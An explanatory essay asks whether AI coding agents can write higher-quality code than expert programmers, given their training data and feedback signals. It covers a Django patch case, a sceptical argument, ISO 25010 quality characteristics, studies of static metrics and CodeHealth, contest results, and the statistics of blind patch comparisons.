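# Can AI write better code than expert programmers, given the training data and feedback available?

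## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. Programmers mostly use them as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps to complete a task. These systems now pass most of the standard tests of whether code works. People disagree about whether they can write better code than an expert programmer, meaning code that works and is also clear, well designed, secure, fast and easy to change. Much of the disagreement is about training, especially where a model could learn that one working program is better than another.

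A case from Django, a widely used framework for building websites, shows that code can pass all its tests and still be faulty. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts it in slightly simplified form. Someone reported that a database operation produced duplicates, and a contributor proposed adding one call to `distinct()`, a function that asks the database to drop repeated rows. The project accepted the fix quickly because all the tests passed. Developers later noticed that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the database systems that Django applications run on, and removed the change. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years.

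It closed after a new pull request, a proposed change to a repository that is reviewed before it is merged. In the review thread, several developers compared three fixes: `distinct()` again; `dict.fromkeys()`, which removes the repeats in Python after the data has arrived; and `Exists()`, which has the database check only whether a matching record exists, so repeats need not arise. They discussed where each would work and what effects it might have, and chose `Exists()`.

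The same issue is a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, then has to write a patch, or set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs unit tests, small programs that call pieces of the code with known inputs and check the results. The patch should make the tests that failed before the fix pass, without breaking those that already passed. Yu and colleagues gave the task to a coding agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the most advanced models. The agent chose `distinct()` and passed every test. The developers' own `Exists()` patch also passes them all, so the two are equal on the benchmark, although Django's reviewers had considered both approaches and accepted only `Exists()`.

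One might object that the `distinct()` patch is partly just wrong, and that a test on PostgreSQL would have caught it. That is true. Yu and colleagues reply that more tests would help, but that reviewers also turn patches down over matters that tests rarely reach, such as how a project handles errors or whether a patch duplicates something the project already has. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner, if smaller, example in *Needle in the Repo*. A function named `add` has to work for several types of number. One version repeats the function once for each type, and another defines it once for all types. Both pass all the unit tests, but the first needs a further copy whenever someone wants a new type. (The judge in this example is a check that the researchers wrote. A real reviewer might well shrug at four one-line copies.)

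In an actual project, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides which changes to merge. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review patches, it offered them three main grounds for refusal: the change does not do its job, it breaks other code, or the code quality is poor, for instance because the code is verbose or ignores the project's standards. Code quality here means how good code is beyond functional correctness, which is whether it does what someone asked for. AI code would be superhuman in quality if it ranked above expert code on the same tasks, reliably and across many kinds of task, according to informed judges or based on later outcomes.

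### How a coding model learns

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes three stages of training: pre-training on code, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers mix and repeat these stages in practice, but each draws on a different source of information, and the sceptical argument is about those sources.

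In pre-training, a model learns to predict existing code. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, including code from public sites such as GitHub, and split it into tokens, which are short pieces such as `return` or `+`. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a file contains `return a + b`, and the model, given `return a +`, assigns `b` a probability of 0.2. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make that probability slightly higher. Over the whole collection, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far).

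To predict code well, a model has to learn the grammar of programming languages, the usual way to call a library, which names and structures tend to go together, and even the habits of a particular project if enough of it is in the input. But the model is trained to predict whatever came next in the file, whether the code was clumsy or elegant, and the data includes the reason for a decision only if somebody wrote it down. Jain (2026) points out in the dissertation *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* that the training collections also consist of static source code, which gives a model little direct information about what the code does when it runs.

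Fine-tuning on chosen examples uses the same calculation on a much smaller collection. Each example pairs a task with a response that a person or program selected for the model to copy. For a coding agent, the response may be a whole working session, including every file the agent opened and command it ran. This stage can teach a model to follow instructions, work through tasks in a sensible order, and favour one of the many styles in its pre-training data. Any judgement it adds comes from how the examples were selected. If developers keep only the sessions that end with passing tests, as in some of the training that Jain describes, the examples contain information about passing tests but not about which of two passing solutions a maintainer would prefer.

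Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example solution. The model attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. In a common version of the method, each attempt gets a weight equal to its score minus the average, which is +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones.

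In principle, this stage can teach anything that the model sometimes produces and the scorer can recognise, including solutions that appear in no example. The limitation is the scorer. Jain describes DeepSWE, an agent whose reinforcement learning used the test suite as its only reward. Suppose a model is trained this way on the Django issue and three attempts pass, one using `Exists()` and two using `distinct()`. All three get +0.625, so training makes both fixes more likely, but it reinforces `distinct()` twice as much because it appeared twice.

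### The argument from data and feedback

The sceptical case appears in a few sentences of Adam Tornhill's essay *Why Human-Level AI Won't Be Enough*, which is mostly about something else. Tornhill expects AI to make software so large and so quick to change that even expert-level code would let too many faults through, and he would rather see organisations build environments in which unreliable agents still produce acceptable results. Superhuman code quality would be another way out, and he does not find it realistic. Where would the training data and the feedback signal come from? (A feedback signal is any score or verdict on a model's output that training can use to make better outputs more likely.) Developers could turn to synthetic data, meaning training tasks, solutions or verdicts that models or programs produce instead of people, but then, he asks, "from what and whom?" The hardest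 decisions in software are contextual, he adds, and rarely come with labels. With the steps he leaves tacit filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Much of code quality lies in contextual decisions: choices whose right answer depends on facts outside the code at hand, such as project conventions, users or future plans.
2. A model learns to make these decisions well only from labelled examples, each of which pairs a piece of code or a decision with a trustworthy verdict on how good it is, or from a feedback signal that ranks one decision above another.
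3. People have recorded few such examples, and those show expert level at best.
4. Feedback signals that are cheap to compute measure other things.
5. Synthetic data carries no judgement that its generator and its filter lacked.
6. So present data and signals will not yield superhuman code quality.

Much ordinary experience supports the first premise. Jahić (2026), in *The contextual gap in GenAI for software engineering*, calls contextual knowledge an essential part of understanding the problem a system should solve, and gives security in online banking as an example of what people in a field take for granted. Even very small choices can depend on context. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, describe pairs of functions that pass the same tests but treat missing data differently. The human version raises an error, while the agent's version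 silently substitutes a default value. Which is right depends on what the rest of the program requires and what whoever extends it later will expect.

Premise 3 is a claim about what programmers write down. The Django thread is unusual in giving three options with reasons for and against each. More often, as Yu and colleagues explain, a review comment mixes several considerations, one consideration is spread across several pull requests, or a reviewer proposes a solution and the reason for it appears elsewhere, if at all. The second half of the premise, that the examples show expert-level work at best, matters only if a learner cannot surpass its examples, which is a separate question.

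Unit tests are the obvious example of premise 4. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that passing them covers only the behaviour they test, and that a correct patch may still add duplicated logic, fragile assumptions or needless complexity. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can also be too strict as a general standard, because developers wrote them to check one specific change, often after long exchanges with maintainers. Some goals can hardly be scored automatically at all, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives documentation quality as an example.

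Premise 5 is close to true by definition, so it is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a model writes a thousand solutions and a test suite filters out the ones that fail. The remaining set adds information the model lacked about which solutions pass, but nothing about which of them a maintainer would merge, unless the filter also checks for that. The premise is therefore compatible with good synthetic data wherever a good filter exists.

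This is an argument by elimination. Premises 1 and 2 describe what a model would need, and premises 3 to 5 rule out the sources developers might get it from: human records, automatic scores and machine-made substitutes for either. The argument works only if it rules out every source, but premise 4 covers only feedback signals that are easy to compute. A maintainer's verdict is also a feedback signal, and it measures more or less the right thing, though it is harder to obtain. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic has to add that nobody can gather enough of these verdicts and that a model trained to imitate them would not be a good enough replacement. Both claims are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

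The word "much" in premise 1 leaves a smaller gap, because some of code quality depends little or not at all on context. For instance, a program can time another program, and the six steps don't rule out a model that writes faster-running code than experts do. The conclusion still holds if superhuman code quality is defined as holding across many kinds of task, but it then depends partly on that definition.

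Premise 2, which assumes that general reasoning ability cannot replace examples, looks like the most open to objection of the five. An engineer who joins a new project has no labelled examples from that project either. She reads the code and old discussions, asks what the team plans to do next and reasons from there. A model that reasons well enough might do the same. It could learn from the documentation that Django applications run on several database systems, become suspicious of `distinct()` for that reason, and try the patch on PostgreSQL before submitting it. It would not need an example labelled "`Exists()` is better". A defender of the premise would answer that the engineer has spent years watching her own decisions go wrong, which is itself a feedback signal, and that reasoning can produce a list of considerations without settling how much weight each deserves. This answer seems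 right for some decisions and wrong for others. Careful reasoning could probably handle the database problem, but it looks much harder to work out from general knowledge whether to accept slower code now so that next year's feature will be easier to build.

The argument also depends on the training data and feedback now available, so it does not rule out superhuman code quality in principle. Tornhill says only that he does not consider it a realistic path. If companies paid a thousand maintainers to rank patches for five years, or followed projects for long enough to record which decisions later caused trouble, premise 3 would weaken and the sceptic would need a new argument. METR gives a related caution about its reviews of AI-written patches. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually do, so a rejected patch does not establish a fundamental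 limit on what the agents can do.

### The argument from past forecasts

Tornhill adds a second reason for doubt, unrelated to training. He says that for most of the last fifty years, people have expected artificial general intelligence within a few years. The term roughly means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The implied argument is that the prediction of superhuman AI code resembles those premature predictions, and so deserves less confidence than its supporters ask for.

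The argument from failed forecasts is an induction from a track record and does not depend on how coding models learn, so it cannot repair a fault in the six steps. If somebody shows that an easily obtained signal does measure good design, the failed forecasts do not rebut that. A sceptic who gives up the argument from forecasts can still rely on the premises about data and feedback.

How much the track record of past predictions should count depends on how closely they resemble this one. Code quality is a narrower target than general intelligence, and a system could conceivably reach it while remaining poor at many other things. A record of forecasts that named too early a date is a reason to push the expected date back, perhaps by a lot, but a much weaker reason to think that AI will never write better code than experts.

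## What code quality is and why it depends on context

The sceptic's first premise is that much of code quality lies in decisions that depend on context. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as quality. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for describing the quality of software and other computing products. Its 2023 edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability (roughly, how well people can operate the product), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

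Research on AI-written code mostly uses four notions from this scheme. Functional correctness, one part of functional suitability, means that the product gives its intended users accurate results. Efficiency means that it does its job within the time allowed and without wasting processor time, memory or other resources. A secure product gives people and other programs only the access to data they are entitled to, and resists attack. A maintainable product is easy for its "intended maintainers" to change. The standard divides maintainability further into modularity (changing one component doesn't affect the others), reusability, analysability (a maintainer can work out what a change will affect, or why something failed), modifiability (changes don't introduce defects) and testability.

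Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, sorted 109 papers on generated code by these characteristics. Security received 34 per cent of the attention, efficiency 23 per cent and maintainability 17 per cent. Participants in the researchers' two workshops with people from industry put maintainability and readability first, and the researchers conclude that the priorities of research and practice don't match. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because they count readability (13 per cent) and modularity (2 per cent) separately. Adding these to maintainability brings the total to about 32 per cent, nearly as much as security.

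None of this determines whether users like the product. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25019, covers quality in use, which arc42's reference page for software architects, *ISO/IEC 25019*, explains as the outcome of people's interaction with a system. An online shop can delight its customers even if its code is so tangled that every change takes a week. In ISO/IEC 25010, maintainability is the only one of the nine characteristics without a significant direct influence on ordinary users. They notice poor maintainability later, when new features arrive slowly or break old ones. When a shortcut saves work today but makes more work for everyone who changes the code afterwards, programmers call the result technical debt. Participants in Sun and colleagues' workshops worried that generated code would make this debt build up faster.

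The standard defines terms for describing quality but provides no overall score. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, how much each characteristic matters depends on who uses the system, what they want from it, and the situation and technical environment in which they use it. A trading firm may accept obscure code that saves a millisecond, while a charity that runs a report once a month has no good reason to make that trade. Two experts can therefore agree on every definition but rank the same two patches in opposite orders, and both can be right about their own projects.

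### What a program can measure from the text

Some aspects of maintainability leave traces that a program can count without running the code. Programmers call the results static measures. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It treats code as a graph in which each node is a stretch of commands that always run together, and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to the next. The formula is M = E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. M is the number of independent paths through the code. Take a function that sets a fee:

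```python
def fee(amount, member):
    if amount <= 0:
        return 0
    if member:
        return 1
    return 3
```

The two tests, the three `return` lines and a shared exit make six nodes. Each test has two ways out and each `return` leads to the exit, so there are seven edges, and M = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. Now take a shorter version:

```python
def fee(amount, member):
    return (amount > 0) * (3 - 2 * member)
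```

Python treats true as 1 and false as 0 in arithmetic, so this function returns the same fees as long as `member` is true or false. It has one node, an exit and one edge between them, which gives M = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The score has dropped by two thirds, but the code is worse. A reader has to work through the formula to learn that members pay 1 and everyone else pays 3. Adding a student fee of 2 would take two more lines in the first version but a new formula in this one.

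Splitting a function is a more legitimate way to lower the score. If a programmer moves one of the two tests into a helper function, each function has M = 2, but the total rises from 3 to 4. This may well improve the code, since short functions with good names are easier to follow, but an arbitrary split would change the scores in the same way.

Other static measures are just as simple. A duplication count records how many lines or blocks appear more than once. A linter is a program that checks code against a list of rules, such as "no unused variables", and the number of warnings it gives is another measure.

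Code can improve on one of these measures and barely change on another. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had an agent clean up a Java library by working through warnings from SonarQube, a static analyser sold by their employer, SonarSource. Warnings fell from 2,711 to 694. Cognitive complexity, another static measure, which estimates how hard the control flow is to follow, fell only from 108 to 103 per thousand lines. Trivedi and Schmitt explain that pulling helpers out of a huge function spreads the complexity over more functions without removing it.

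A high score is still a good reason to look more closely at the code, and few reviewers would welcome a function with 60 independent paths. But the tools that compute these scores measure little beyond the structure of the text, and Patel and colleagues report that current metrics miss some of the maintenance work that agent code creates later. None of the measures above would distinguish Django's `Exists()` fix from the `distinct()` patch on the basis of which databases people use.

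### Where the deciding fact lies

Contextual decisions require facts from outside the code at hand, and how hard they are for a model depends heavily on where those facts are.

The easiest context for an agent to find is elsewhere in the repository. For example, the project may already have a function for parsing dates, or a rule that errors go through a particular class. An agent can find these by searching properly, so a duplicate date parser is hard to blame on a lack of data.

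Other facts are recorded only in the project's history. Django's developers had once accepted `distinct()` and then removed it. The code as it stood before the second fix showed no sign of this, but the old commits and discussions did. An agent can read these too, if it has access and thinks to look.

Some facts exist only in people's heads. The sales team may have promised a customer that an old file format will keep working, or the one engineer who understands the billing system may be about to leave. Jahić describes extracting such knowledge as one of the main challenges of software architecture, and architects have to talk to the people who commissioned the system to get it. A model without this knowledge will make assumptions, as a human would, and the person who reads the result may not notice them. Jahić cites Liang Yu's 2025 study of 18 practitioners at Ericsson, which found that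 language models rarely helped with complex tasks that called for specialised domain knowledge or deeper thought about architecture. Models have improved a lot since then. Better reasoning does not reveal a promise that nobody wrote down, though it may make a model more likely to ask about one.

Finally, some decisions depend on what will happen later, such as whether the product will ever need a second currency or whether traffic will grow tenfold. Nobody knows this in advance, so experts guess, drawing on their experience of how similar guesses turned out. These are the only decisions where a model could beat experts without knowing anything they don't, by guessing better. To learn to do so from examples, it would need a record of decisions and their outcomes.

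A small logging task shows how the future can separate two patches that behave identically today. It comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark in which maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, present on behalf of Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to a C++ project and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the output channel that programs conventionally use for problems. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, roughly like this:

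```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it, and wrote the rest to standard error directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but Lu and colleagues point out that the model's version assumes at every call that `LOG_WARNING()` and standard error (`std::cerr`) are the same stream. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the maintainer's version needs no other edits. In the model's version, the first line of each warning goes to the file and the rest stays on the screen until somebody finds and fixes every call.

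This decision may depend little on context. The safer version takes no extra work, so nobody needs to know whether the project will ever redirect its warnings. The task description also asked the agent to "encapsulate" the warnings, which roughly means hiding such details behind one function. A model could get this right from a general principle found in many programming books. Knowing what a project will need matters more when preparing for it takes a lot of work, for example when support for a second currency would take an extra month and the company may never sell abroad.

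In this hypothetical case, no general principle decides whether the code is good. Two companies use the same code to charge a customer's card. It sends the payment provider an order number and an amount, and if no answer arrives within ten seconds, it sends the same request again, up to three times. The first company's provider recognises a repeated order number and ignores the second request. Retrying is right for this company, because otherwise a brief network fault would lose a sale. The second company's provider uses the order number only to print it on the customer's statement. If the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, a retry may charge the customer twice. This company should ask the provider what happened to the first request before sending another.

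The code is identical in both companies, and so is every static measure of it. A test suite with a simulated provider would pass in both, unless its author knew how the real provider treats repeats. A single label, "good retry logic" or "bad retry logic", would be wrong for one of the two companies. The label is useful only if it comes with information about how the provider treats repeats, which might be in a contract, in the provider's documentation or remembered by whoever set up the account.

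Double charging is a bug, and so a matter of functional correctness. Decisions about correctness and security can depend on context, as decisions about maintainability do, which if anything supports the sceptic's first premise. But as with Django's databases, an agent that can read the right documentation may need no further training to avoid this bug.

### Whether quality matters when machines maintain the code

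So far the maintainer has been a person, and many rules of good style follow from the limits of human memory and attention. Functions should be short because people can keep only so much in mind, and duplication is bad because somebody who fixes a fault in one copy may overlook the others. If coding agents did all the maintenance and nobody read the code, these rules might no longer be useful. Duplication, for example, would do little harm if an agent reliably found every copy of a function and changed them all in the same way.

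The definition in ISO/IEC 25010 allows for this, since it refers to the intended maintainers, whoever or whatever they are. Quality could still matter, because as long as a program can have more than one structure, some structures will be easier for an agent to change than others, and agents could build up technical debt of their own. If that debt looked very different from the human kind, books and review comments would be a poor guide to avoiding it. Human examples would then be less useful as training data, which would make the sceptic's problem worse. But the problem would also get easier in one way, because a program can record how much effort an agent spends on a change, which is far harder to do with a person.

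So far, agents seem to benefit from some of the same things as people. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested this with CodeHealth, a static score from 1 to 10. It combines the number and severity of "code smells", which are patterns such as deep nesting that tend to make code hard for people to understand. The researchers took 5,000 short Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Half were healthy, with a score of 9 or more, and half were not, but all of them passed their tests. Language models then had to refactor each one, meaning improve its design without changing its behaviour, and the researchers ran the tests again. These are the shares of refactorings that broke at least one test:

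| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | yes |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | yes |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | no |
| Claude Code (agent, same model) | 3.8% | 5.2% | no |

The five medium-sized open models clearly did better on healthy code. Claude's results suggest the same, but Borg and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 of the solutions to save money, and may have missed a real difference. Claude Code's low figures also make it look somewhat better than it is. Most of its successful edits did not change the CodeHealth score, because the agent had mainly renamed variables and tidied the formatting, which is unlikely to break much.

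Even for the open models, CodeHealth only weakly predicted whether a particular refactoring would break. Simple classifiers that used CodeHealth, length and how predictable the code was to each model scored only 0.54 to 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth was the most informative of the three measures. Contest code is also an unusual sample, because people write it quickly and rarely have to maintain it.

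Borg and Tornhill also have a commercial interest, since they work for CodeScene, the company that sells CodeHealth, and Tornhill founded it. Their two co-authors are at Lund University. CodeScene (2026) announced the paper with the claim that AI assistants raise defect risk "by at least 30 percent" in unhealthy code. That claim is stronger than the results support. For the open models, the increase ranges from about 17 to 45 per cent and is below 30 for two of the five, and a broken refactoring of a contest solution is quite different from a defect in a real product.

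In the same announcement, Tornhill says that AI cannot determine what good code looks like and that CodeHealth supplies "that ground truth". This seems to conflict with the essay in which he asks where a feedback signal for superhuman code would come from. If a score computed in seconds were the ground truth about good code, premise 4 would be doubtful. The two positions are compatible only if CodeHealth covers the local structure of code and leaves out the contextual decisions. That seems the better reading, since nothing in the score reflects the differences between the two payment companies.

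Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment is closer to everyday work and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code. They prepared six pairs of repositories. Both repositories in a pair behaved the same, but one was clean and the other messy by SonarQube's rules. The agent attempted 33 tasks ten times each on both the clean and messy versions. It passed about the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3 per cent) as on messy code (92.1 per cent). On clean code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. Results varied a lot between tasks. Excluding six control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens on clean code in 16 tasks and more in 11.

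For a capable agent doing one job, then, messy code mostly seems to make the work more expensive. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that, across 465 pull requests written by agents, the score also predicts the cost of having an agent review them. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a follow-up to the refactoring study and a self-described first exploration, links poor health to higher token use when models write tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in a code-quality product or from users of the same metric. The SonarSource result is perhaps the most credible part, because a company that sells code cleaning would presumably have preferred the pass rate to rise.

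None of these experiments compared code that people find clean with code organized to suit agents. They show that agents benefit somewhat from habits developed for human readers, but not whether other habits would help agents more. As long as people review changes and answer for the results, the intended maintainers include people, and an expert's view of what is readable remains authoritative. If people no longer did either, the better test of code would be how much work later changes to it required.

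## What would count as superhuman code quality

"Better than an expert" can mean several things. The comparison may be with a typical professional, the best individual in the field, or a team of experts with ample time. The claim may cover one task or everything programmers do, and one aspect of quality or all of them together. It may hold at equal cost or only with an unlimited budget.

Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends heavily on whom it is compared with. Suppose judges prefer an AI's patch to an expert's 60 per cent of the time, and that the quality of both follows the same bell curve, with the AI's centred slightly higher. The AI's patch would then beat the best of three experts' patches only about 35 per cent of the time. It would still be the most likely of the four to win, since four equally good competitors would each win 25 per cent of the time. But a team of experts that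 drafts three solutions and correctly picks the best would usually do better than the AI.

A system can also outperform every human on one task but not on another. In September 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI entered AI systems in the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of students solve algorithmic puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no human team solved. But Google DeepMind (2025) notes that the AI's solutions and the best human ones together would have solved all 12, so human teams must have solved both problems that Gemini missed.

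The comparison also depends on cost and time. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished ahead of 804 programmers in a four-hour contest, at a cost of roughly $1,300. A programmer paid $100 an hour would have cost $400. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won the open-ended division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where contestants seek the highest score on a problem with no known best answer. Przemysław Dębiak, the previous year's winner, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). If he is roughly right, the system was superhuman over two days but might not have beaten people given two weeks.

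AI code should count as better than an expert's if people who know what the project needs would choose it overall. It shouldn't have to win on every dimension of quality, because one expert's code rarely beats another's on all of them. The expert in the comparison should know the project and have as much time as such work normally gets. Cost is best judged separately, since code can be good even if it was expensive to write.

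### The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, made "superhuman coder" a technical term. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it for a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

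For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents, each finishing in 16 minutes what takes the best engineer an eight-hour day. Together they would do 900 times as much coding as 200 engineers who all worked as fast as the best one.

The quality requirement is much more modest. Apart from speed and cost, Lifland and Jurkovic require the system to do "as good of a job as the combination of all human programmers" at the company. This is a high standard, since it covers every specialist's area, but the system only has to match the programmers, not surpass them. A system would therefore qualify if it wrote exactly the code the staff would have written, only far faster and more cheaply, but not if it wrote better code than any expert and took as long as a person.

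Requiring agents to stay 30 times as fast as the best engineer over a long project tests code quality to some extent, because bad code slows down later work. But a very fast agent could meet the requirement while writing messy code. If messy code made every change take twice as long, an agent that would otherwise be 60 times as fast would still be 30 times as fast.

The steps that Lifland and Jurkovic expect on the way to a superhuman coder are more informative about quality than the definition is. In one step, agents have to work on software with more than 500,000 lines in the files they change. In another, they have to do the same kind of work without supplied tests and with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Two professional forecasters who contributed estimates thought this loss of feedback would be the hardest step. They estimated that it would take about 18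 months of progress at the 2024 pace, while Lifland estimated 6 and Jurkovic 3. One of their reasons was that agents would have to handle the unclear and changing preferences of dozens of people, which is close to the sceptic's point about contextual decisions.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later moved to a milestone that requires less speed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, with the project progressing as fast as it would with human coders working without AI. This definition removes most of the superhuman speed requirement, but it is still based on productivity.

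Some programmers in online discussions set a different bar, under which a coding agent is superhuman when its pull requests pass a competent team's review without a person steering it. They use agents every day but say they still have to tell them which architecture to choose and stop them from patching over a problem instead of fixing its cause. Producing working code faster than a person isn't enough to make a tool better at coding, though others in these discussions argue that it is. A code editor can rename a function across 400 files in a second, but that doesn't make it a better programmer than its user.

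Passing review without steering is a much better measure of code quality than speed, because reviewers can object to poor design. But it is also a test of parity, since competent programmers routinely pass review, and they too get some steering from review comments. Passing also shows only that a patch was good enough, so if an expert's patch and an AI's patch both pass, someone still has to compare them.

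### What a contest win measures

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, and the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder, the system had the same five hours as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem itself in nine submissions.

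Under the rules ICPC publishes for its 2026 finals, such a victory depends on how many problems a team solves, with total time breaking ties. Judges reject a program if it doesn't compile, crashes, exceeds the time limit, or gives a wrong answer. Each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solves generally adds 20 minutes to its total time. Eight rejections before a correct answer would therefore add 160 minutes, but the only entrant to solve 12 problems would still finish first. A software maintainer might be less willing to accept eight broken patches before a working one.

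By these rules the result was superhuman, even compared with the best team present. But it was superhuman only in functional correctness, achieved within a time limit. An accepted program with meaningless variable names, the same block pasted in five places, and a formula as obscure as `(amount > 0) * (3 - 2 * member)` would score the same as a clear one. Efficiency also counts only up to a point, since a program that runs in a tenth of the allowed time gets no extra credit.

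The problems also leave out most decisions that depend on context. The problem statement specifies what the program has to do, and contestants have no older code to fit in with, no team conventions to follow, and no next version to plan for. A contestant who prepares for future changes is wasting time. The ranking therefore doesn't measure whether the winning programs were well written.

Newer results strengthen the evidence about correctness but don't change this limit. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system also won the division for exact solutions, solving all five problems and scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems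 of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best human scored 498.27.

These wins count against any general claim that AI cannot surpass the best human programmers. But they come from a field where a program can check each answer, and the sceptic's argument is about work where such checking is much harder.

### Measuring superiority

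Researchers can measure speed and a few other aspects of code quality directly. In AtCoder's open-ended division, a program likewise computes each contestant's score.

The most direct evidence of maintainability would be what happens later, such as how many faults appear and how long the next change takes. But a project normally merges only one of two competing patches, so nobody learns how the other would have fared. Researchers could copy the repository, put one patch in each copy, and randomly assign programmers to the copies to make the same later changes. This is slow and expensive, and it covers only the changes the researchers thought of.

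A blind pairwise comparison is quicker. Researchers give a judge who knows the project two working patches for the same task, one from an AI and one from an expert, in random order, and ask which she would rather merge and maintain. Even with the names removed, she may recognize the AI's patch by its style, such as a comment explaining every line. Researchers can run both patches through the same formatting tool, but deleting needless comments would improve the code they are trying to assess.

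The number of comparisons depends on how large the AI's advantage is. Suppose the true preference for its code is p, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. They need about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. For p = 0.6 this gives 194. If the two sides were equally good, the AI's share of 194 verdicts would fall between about 43 and 57 per cent in 95 per cent of such experiments. Researchers would therefore look for at least 111 verdicts in its favour, and a true preference of 60 per cent would produce that many about four times in five.

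Real verdicts are noisier, since maintainers sometimes disagree about the same patch. If 30 per cent of verdicts are effectively coin flips, a true preference of 60 per cent is measured as 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57 per cent. The measured advantage shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it roughly doubles to 400.

| True preference for AI code | Comparisons needed, no coin flips | Comparisons needed, 30% coin flips |
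|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 98 |
| 60% | 194 | 399 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,600 |

These figures assume that every verdict is independent. If ten judges look at each pair of patches, their verdicts will tend to agree, so ten verdicts on one pair carry less information than one verdict on each of ten pairs. With a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same pair, researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many verdicts, or about 540 instead of 194, spread over 54 pairs.

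An average can also hide a weakness. A 60 per cent preference might consist of 80 per cent on bug fixes and 40 per cent on new features, which would not be superiority across many kinds of task. Testing five kinds separately, each to the same standard, takes 970 comparisons even without noise. This would take a lot of expert time, but a large AI company could easily pay for it.

### Recognising code that one could not have written

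A blind test can reveal superhuman code only if the judges can recognise code that is better than their own. Often they can, because comparing two solutions is easier than finding a good one. A Django reviewer who would never have thought of `Exists()` can still understand why it avoids duplicate rows.

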